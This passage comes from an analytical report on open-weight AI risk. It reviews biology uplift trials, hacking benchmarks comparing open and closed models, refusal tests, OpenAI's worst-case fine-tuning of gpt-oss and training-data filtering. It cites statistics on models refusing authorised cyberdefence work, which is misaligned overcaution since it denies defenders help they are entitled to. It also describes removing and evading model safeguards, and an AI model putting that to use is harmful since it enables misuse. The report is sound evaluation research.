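Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. But a new open-weight model reaches both groups at once, as Kimi K3 did. The developer's own policy may also affect how quickly each group finds a substitute. The Next Web reports that the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable, which means training on its answers. If the accusation is right, offering Fable to the public helped create an open substitute for it.

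The two results about delay still hold when some releases reach everyone together, because each calculation uses only one group's rate. The policy scores change slightly. In an invented example, 0.6 of each baseline rate comes from such shared releases. The chance that attackers have a substitute after one year while defenders still lack one then falls from 30 to 15 percent. Controlled access does less harm as a result, but its score improves only from −1.46 to −1.37, and it stays in third place.

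Constant rates are harder to defend. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier and describes that gap as stable for several years. If everyone waited six months for the next open model, release would add the full q for every group during that time and nothing afterwards. Under Commey's formula, release instead adds 0.79q for attackers after three months and still adds 0.39q after a year. The first result doesn't require constant rates. It holds whenever attackers are more likely than defenders to have a substitute at every date, which may happen even when both can download the same file. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can obtain more easily than a small hospital.

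The third assumption is that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that Glasswing restricted one model but not the capability, because two security firms soon got comparable results with older open-weight models. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If an older model already provides 70 percent of the capability, release adds at most 0.3q, even for opportunists. A model that can replace Mythos Preview for finding flaws may not replace it for a complete break-in, so each task needs its own estimate.

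### The earlier debate about publishing research

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) responded to the debate in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* by asking when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it spreads. Commey's substitution and deployment rates quantify some of these factors.

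Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Published weights particularly help those who can run a model but cannot afford to train one. That group includes small defenders as well as opportunistic attackers.

Commey counts rival releases as substitutes, while Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore them because they want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should take. The asbestos mines example raised the same problem. In the invented example above, leaving out shared releases reduces the rates to 0.35 for sophisticated attackers and 0.10 for defenders. After one year, release then adds 0.70q for sophisticated attackers and 0.90q for defenders, which is more for both groups than when shared releases are counted.

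Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against applying lessons from software to other fields. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. No similar fix exists for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and some viruses have no vaccine. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

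The same disagreement returned in 2026. The industry letter against prohibiting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Dario Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defence takes years. At Commey's baseline rates, release helps attackers more than defenders after one year if the model is less than 78 percent as useful to defenders as to attackers. Models could easily fall below that level in biology even if they do not in software.

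### Six unmeasured quantities

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take, and how much they pay, to get one that they can legally use.
3. How long it takes to get from access to a tested protection in use.
4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
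5. How much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and whether it costs more to turn capability into protection than into attacks.
6. How often hosts' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own systems.

Partial figures exist for some of these quantities. The AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is relevant to the first two, but it measures when comparable models appear, not when a given group can use them. Glasswing's patch counts are relevant to the third. For the sixth, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyberdefence competition and found that models refused 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 6.6 percent for an open-source model and 19.5 percent for the most safety-focused one. Commey gives no figure for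 the fourth, although opportunistic misuse changed the share of controlled access more than any other input whose effect he reports.

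## Trials with people: how much access to AI adds

Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes the number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable. Researchers can directly test part of this by measuring whether people with an AI model succeed at a task more often than similar people with only the internet. They call the difference in success rates uplift. A good trial assigns the model at random, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't. Most published trials concern biology.

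### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of hands-on work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without instruction, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

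Seventy-seven of them had the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their hosts' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with every known AI tool blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five people in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take the internet group's rate as exact, the true rate with AI could be from under 2 percent to about 17 percent. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but a large benefit is still possible.

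Almost everyone had expected more successes. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Their forecasts came to 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need roughly 320 people in each group.

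AI appears to have helped more when partial progress is counted. When growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. That difference just misses statistical significance, though it is significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they added this analysis afterwards, it deserves less weight than one registered in advance, but it fits the step-by-step results.

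Records of what participants did suggest that the benefit was small partly because the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and novices had no way to notice the errors. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but people who used the models more did no better at that task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells and a steady hand look like.

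*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, compared employees who had a reasoning model with others who had only the internet, on a shorter task with bacteria. It had ten participants, enough to test the method but too few to determine the size of any effect.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on desk work. The study came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It had 57 participants, all novices in biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science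 backgrounds and programming experience, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI on long computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Most of them did one task.

AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, multiplying the share of correct answers by about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one, which were about 1 to 19 without AI and about 1 to 5 with it.

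On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without it and 22.2 percent for experts with only the internet. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 percent and the novices using them scored 25.3 percent, so many participants must have rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

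AI did not help on one long virology task, where novices with AI scored 53.4 percent and novices without it scored 58.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the published paper the task was based on. They suggest that participants therefore did not have to find the right source, the step where AI might have helped most. The result is weaker than the others because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

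### Trained scientists

Early trials compared trained people's written plans for biological attacks and used AI models that are now far out of date. RAND, an American research institute, tested 2023 models with 36 people and found no significant difference from using the internet alone. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

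Anthropic's trials are more recent but very small. In the early ones, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, some using only the internet and others using Claude as well. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in such trials contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

A harder test appears in the system card for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model in April 2026 to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no weapons experience, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus that other scientists had already described. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6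 averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but the text of the card gives neither the internet group's average nor an interval. Nobody wrote a protocol without critical failures, and Anthropic says even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

Later cards contain fewer comparisons with people who had no AI. In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet and reported "significant uplift", but gave no figures. It mentioned no control group for five teams that planned biological attacks with the same model. In the exercises with people in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, every team had the model. Seven of nine participants in one exercise said they could not have completed it without the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and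 Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar statements from the November card: 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

Such statements are a poor substitute for a control group. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it had. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 card, points out that most of Anthropic's judgement of the risk depends on exercises with human participants. Without a control group, that judgement depends on experts' opinions of the plans.

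### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and work | Models | Safeguards | Result against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | Mid-2025 | Filters off | 5.2% against 6.6% finished; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer tasks | Mostly first half of 2025 | On | Over 17% against about 5% correct; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
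| Anthropic, virus protocol | 18 biologists with doctorates, writing | April 2026 | Removed | Significantly better; no interval in the text |
| Anthropic, chemistry | 10 chemists with doctorates, planning | June 2026 | Removed | "Significant uplift"; no figures |

The two large studies of novices probably got different results because they tested different kinds of work. A model can supply most of the answer to a written question. In a laboratory it can describe a technique, but the novice still has to perform it, judge the result by eye and recognise when the advice was wrong. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models of about the same generation. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the study with the larger effect left them on.

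Chance may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found an improvement of about three and a half times on written questions, which is above Hong and colleagues' upper estimate of 2.62 times for a typical laboratory task. But the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to about two and a half times, so the two ranges overlap.

It is still unclear whether AI helps beginners or specialists more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students, and Anthropic's chemistry reviewers found Mythos 5 more useful to people with more expertise. But in a June exercise on a crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better. Each exercise had five or six teams, so one strong team could have changed which group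 did better.

The trials do not show the steady increase in help that would be expected from newer models. Ten biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier round of the protocol test averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The difference in failures could come from the extra day, from who took part, or from chance.

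The models in the Active Site trial are about a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps at which a real project might fail with or without AI.

### From AI in general to one feature

All of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. None compares open weights with closed ones, or anonymous users with identified ones. The novices in the Active Site trial used closed models in supervised sessions, on laptops the researchers supplied. Using that trial as evidence about open weights therefore requires assuming that its results also apply to open models.

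Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 15 percent with a hosted model that has safeguards, and 17 percent with a private copy of the same model. The private copy adds 12 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 2 over the hosted model. A trial that compared only the private copy with the internet alone would find the 12-point difference, and a reader might attribute all of it to open weights.

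The larger difference is still useful as an upper limit on the effect of publishing the weights. Publishing them would account for the whole 12 points if downloading were the only way to get a model, and for less if people could get the same help from a hosted one. So a trial that finds little uplift from AI also suggests that open weights could have added little for those people, on those tasks, with models of that quality.

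That limit becomes outdated as models improve. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, people have been able to download models as good as those in the Active Site trial since about the start of 2026, and better ones since then. People who download a model can also train it further on specialist material, which nobody in these trials did. Finally, the limit applies only to each person's chance of success, and publishing a model might cause more harm without changing that chance, because more people try.

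Zhang and colleagues' study gives some indication of how much removing a model's safeguards adds. Of the participants with AI, 89.6 percent gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The study's summary says that they "reported little difficulty", but not mentioning difficulty is different from reporting little of it. If safeguards rarely got in the way, a copy without them would have added little in that study. But many of the questions were ones a student might ask, and safeguards would probably block more requests for help with an actual weapon. Anthropic has also since put broader biology filters on its Fable models, so the difference between a guarded model and an unguarded one may now be larger.

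The trials offer a somewhat closer comparison for tool use. In the virus protocol test, Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with more tools and no human participant. The agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for people using the model. The test does not isolate the effect of tools, because the agent also had no human to misunderstand or overrule it, and the version people used could already search the web.

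Developers that publish weights have contributed little of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial at Anthropic and none at six other companies, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI). The list, from July 2025, omits OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, so other trials may be missing too.

### A trial that would isolate a feature

To find out what a feature adds, researchers would give every group the same model and change only the feature. They would assign people at random, give each group the same training and time, and have the results graded by people who don't know which group produced them, as Active Site did.

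| Feature | Group without it | Group with it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Uses the model on a host's servers, with filters, logs and account bans | Runs the same weights privately and may modify them | How many finish the task, and how long they take |
| Anonymous access | Has accounts linked to a verified identity | Has accounts with no name attached, on the same servers | What people ask for, and how many give up |
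| Tool use | Can only exchange text with the model | Can let it run code and use a browser | How many finish the task, and how much they do themselves |

The open-weights comparison changes several things at once. A third group, using the hosted model with its filters switched off, would show how much the filters alone contribute. Anthropic could run a related test with models it already has. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Anthropic could measure what the safeguards prevent by giving each version to half of a group of volunteers. Comparing existing customers would not work, because Anthropic gives Mythos only to people it has vetted.

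The trial also needs a group that loses the feature but may use anything else that a rule would leave available, such as other models, web search and ordinary software. Researchers could then measure how far people replace the feature with other tools. Active Site's control group could not be used for this because the researchers blocked all AI, and Anthropic's measure of uplift has a similar limit because it uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline.

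A realistic test of safeguards would require people to seek dangerous information, which is an ethical problem. Researchers could instead choose a harmless subject and set the host's filters to block it. Paying participants for each success would give them a reason to evade the filters, split a request across accounts or switch to a private copy of the model, and nobody would learn anything dangerous. The test would be less realistic in measuring the effect of anonymity, because a volunteer who breaks an invented rule under his own name does not risk prison.

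The main practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. The effect of one feature is probably smaller than the effect of AI as a whole, so it takes more people to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 15 percent from one of 20 percent, researchers would need about 900 people in each group, twelve times as many as Active Site had. They would need fewer if they scored the steps that people complete instead of only the final result. Computer tasks would make a large trial cheaper, because they cost less than eight weeks in a laboratory. Having each person work under both conditions would also reduce the number needed, although someone who has learned a method with an agent can't forget it before the next round.

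Testing each feature separately would miss harms that require two of them together. A trial would detect such harms by comparing people given hosted chat, a hosted agent, private chat or a private agent. Evidence of such a harm would be the private agent group doing much better than the separate effects of privacy and tools would predict.

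## Tests of open-weight models against closed ones

Researchers can compare an open-weight model with a closed one by giving both the same tasks without human participants, which is faster and cheaper than running a trial with hundreds of people in each group. Some of these tests measure what a model can do, and others measure which requests it will comply with. The results can differ because a very capable model may refuse to help, while a weak one may comply with every request.

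### The gap in hacking

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. To calculate this gap, AISI matched each open model with a closed model that had performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suited a technically trained beginner, and eight required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

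The other tests used simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking.

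A full run in this network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The models processed the same amount of text, but V4-Pro made less progress. On short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices for hosted access. They don't apply to private attacks, because someone who wants to avoid a host's logs has to pay for hardware instead.

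AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A gap in months does not show how large the difference in ability is. If closed models improve suddenly, open models can fall much further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

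### Kimi K3 and later results

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 more capable than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

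A second test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

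However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, someone who can try ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

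The institutes tested the closed models with their hosts' safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal would therefore get less help from the closed models than the institutes did, and those models' lead over Kimi K3 in usable help is probably smaller than their lead in ability.

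The assessment, last updated on 12 August, covers only the hosted version of Kimi K3. Neither institute appears to have published a test of the downloadable weights since then, so it is unclear how much users could add to the model's abilities by training it further. Other groups have tested newer open models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on an index of hacking ability.

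Several smaller tests from November 2026 suggest a narrower gap. The evaluation company Vals ran models in two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The Israeli security firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and measured how many each model found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ran models against 100 private web exercises and counted only those where the model proved every stage of the attack.

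| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, July | Kimi K3: 32% | Top American models: 76% on average |
| The Last Ones, July | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 | Top American models: step 28.5 on average |
| Vals, both networks | DeepSeek: 73% of goals | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
| A Security, web flaws | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% found | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |
| BB Arena, web exercises | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 21 of 100 | Claude Opus 5: 22 of 100 |

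Part of this difference comes from which closed models were tested. A Security tested no Anthropic model, and BB Arena left out Anthropic's Fable models, so neither measured the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. The kind of task also matters. Vals found the widest difference in its harder network, where a model had to break into one company to reach another. The restricted OpenAI model achieved 27 of the 31 goals there, and DeepSeek achieved 21.

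The best closed models have also improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new AISI network with realistic protections and no planted route for an attacker. Two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, also closed, failed every time. AISI listed many caveats, including that no human defenders were watching and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Running open-weight models in the same network would show whether they are still only a few months behind on the hardest tasks.

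### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

All the tests above used models as their developers supplied them. An attacker can train a downloaded model further, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it could do after such training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out for OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

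They first made a version that almost never refused. They then trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking contests with a command line. They compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss improved substantially and was generally the strongest of the open models. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so part of the apparent effect of open weights comes from tool use.

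The extra training made almost no difference on hacking tasks. The model had never refused these tasks, and the browser helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. It usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

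### Little new harm, compared with what

When Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) presented the same paper at a conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". They measured test scores, so inferring limited harm from them is a judgement, and it also depends on the baseline.

Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss added little, because on most biology tests another one already scored at or near its level. But stronger open models were coming out while OpenAI worked, so the same model might have looked like a larger step if it had been published a few months earlier. SecureBio finished the outside biology tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so those tests covered only one other open model, DeepSeek R1-0528. The altered gpt-oss beat it by roughly three to five points.

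The comparison with o3 has a different weakness, in that it may understate how much gpt-oss adds. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public cannot get. It represents the most that a skilful user might get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. If evasion often fails, or if the host bans the user halfway through, the user gets less from o3 than this version provides, and gpt-oss adds more.

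A third baseline, what people could do without AI, would probably give the largest figure, but Wallace and colleagues did not measure it. They compared the model with human experts on some tests, which shows how good its answers are but not how much they would help a beginner.

One flaw in the study, however, strengthens its conclusion about other open models, but not those about the other two baselines. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but did not train the other open models in the same way. Their true worst case is therefore higher than their scores, and the study probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. Because small increases in risk can accumulate, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

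Moonshot uses a looser baseline. It says it aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The absolute frontier includes closed models, so Moonshot could publish a model far better at hacking than any that people can download, as long as some closed model was better still.

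### What models agree to do

In a pilot reported in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested whether 27 models would answer questions based on real terrorist activity. It graded almost 2,500 responses, and about a third gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find by web search. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content.

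Models complied with requests framed as research 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for identical requests with a stated harmful purpose. They refused about 80 percent of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

Tech Against Terrorism concluded from its results that "open versus closed was not the dividing line". The two safest models were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. The sample included only four closed models, too few to estimate an average difference between open and closed models. But the results show that an open-weight model can refuse as reliably as a good closed one when both run as their developers intended.

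Users can remove the safeguards built into open-weight models. The pilot included two models whose safeguards had already been removed, and one complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent. Comparing open and closed models as released therefore understates the difference relevant to a rule on open weights.

However, a model that answers every question may answer many of them wrongly. The pilot also uses "uplift" to mean a grade given to an answer, whereas a trial such as Active Site's measures what people achieve with the answers. Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum, because it asked single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had identified. A persistent user might get more help, but the pilot cannot measure how many such users there are.

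Developers could run comparable tests before release, but few do so in a form suited to open weights. In a review for RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four criteria and examined 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. This doesn't show that the models are dangerous, but it does mean that most open releases have no test result like OpenAI's.

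### Removing dangerous material from training

Keeping hazardous material out of the training data could be an alternative to withholding the weights, and it is one of the few safeguards that can survive a download. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from the texts used midway through training and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general programming.

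On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks but still beat its predecessor. Since the two versions differ mainly in the filtering, the comparison suggests that removing data slowed the growth of Kimi's hacking ability without reversing it. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out because much of it consists of ordinary programming skill that the developer wants to keep.

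BB Arena's result for the same model is harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 exercises and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, but BB Arena had no unfiltered version of Kimi for comparison, so the filtering may explain little of the difference.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared their biology scores. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models scored similarly, so halving the data had no substantial effect. This is consistent with the research that AISI described earlier, which found that filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than later defences. Halving general biology data is a much weaker measure than removing hazardous material, and OpenAI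 may have removed hazardous material from o4-mini's training data too.

A model can also regain knowledge that its developer filtered out of its training data. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools Preliminary Risks and Considerations* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may help users restore abilities that filtering removed. A strong closed model could therefore weaken the protection built into an open one.

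Filtering also hinders defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, and a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for that. Still, a filtered release lets everyone use the model for other work, which withholding the weights would not. A fair comparison of the two policies would need the filtered model's hacking score after a determined attempt to retrain it, but Moonshot has published figures only for the model as released.

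### From a test score to a harm

A high score shows that a model could help with part of an attack, and a test of an altered copy shows that the model's original safeguards would not prevent this. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can manage everything else involved. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview, the researcher Steph Guerra makes this point about her team's own tests, which found open-weight models with abilities close to those of frontier models, and safeguards that took little money or effort to defeat. She describes getting information from a model as one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and researchers cannot easily test that whole sequence.

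Low scores are also less reassuring than they seem. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many failures would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but someone searching a downloaded program for flaws could fail hundreds of times unnoticed. The scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network exercise without hints, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed a different one.

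*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang proposes that before testing, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including their skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI did part of this when it specified a skilled attacker with millions of dollars, while Tech Against Terrorism tested what someone could get by asking a single question. Their results therefore apply to different kinds of people, and neither test covers what those people would do without an open-weight model.

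## Records of attacks: which models were used and how

Records of real attacks are needed to show that attackers have used open-weight models, because model tests can show only that the models would help. To count as evidence about open weights, a record has to identify the model, show whether the attackers ran it themselves or used it through a host, and give some reason to think that another model would not have worked as well. Most published records identify the model, but few explain how the attackers accessed it, and hardly any directly address whether another model would have worked as well.

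### Forum discussions up to 2025

The broadest record concerns ordinary cybercriminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what members of underground forums tell each other about AI. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

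There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers drew three samples. The first was 300 threads chosen at random, and the second was another 300 spread across the topics that a clustering program had found. For the third, the researchers ran an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on their own server so that the data never left it. It picked out 2,603 more threads that seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. Two researchers then read and classified all 3,203 threads. About four in five of those picked by gpt-oss-20b were relevant, but on their own they gave a misleading picture because they came from a small part of the forums.

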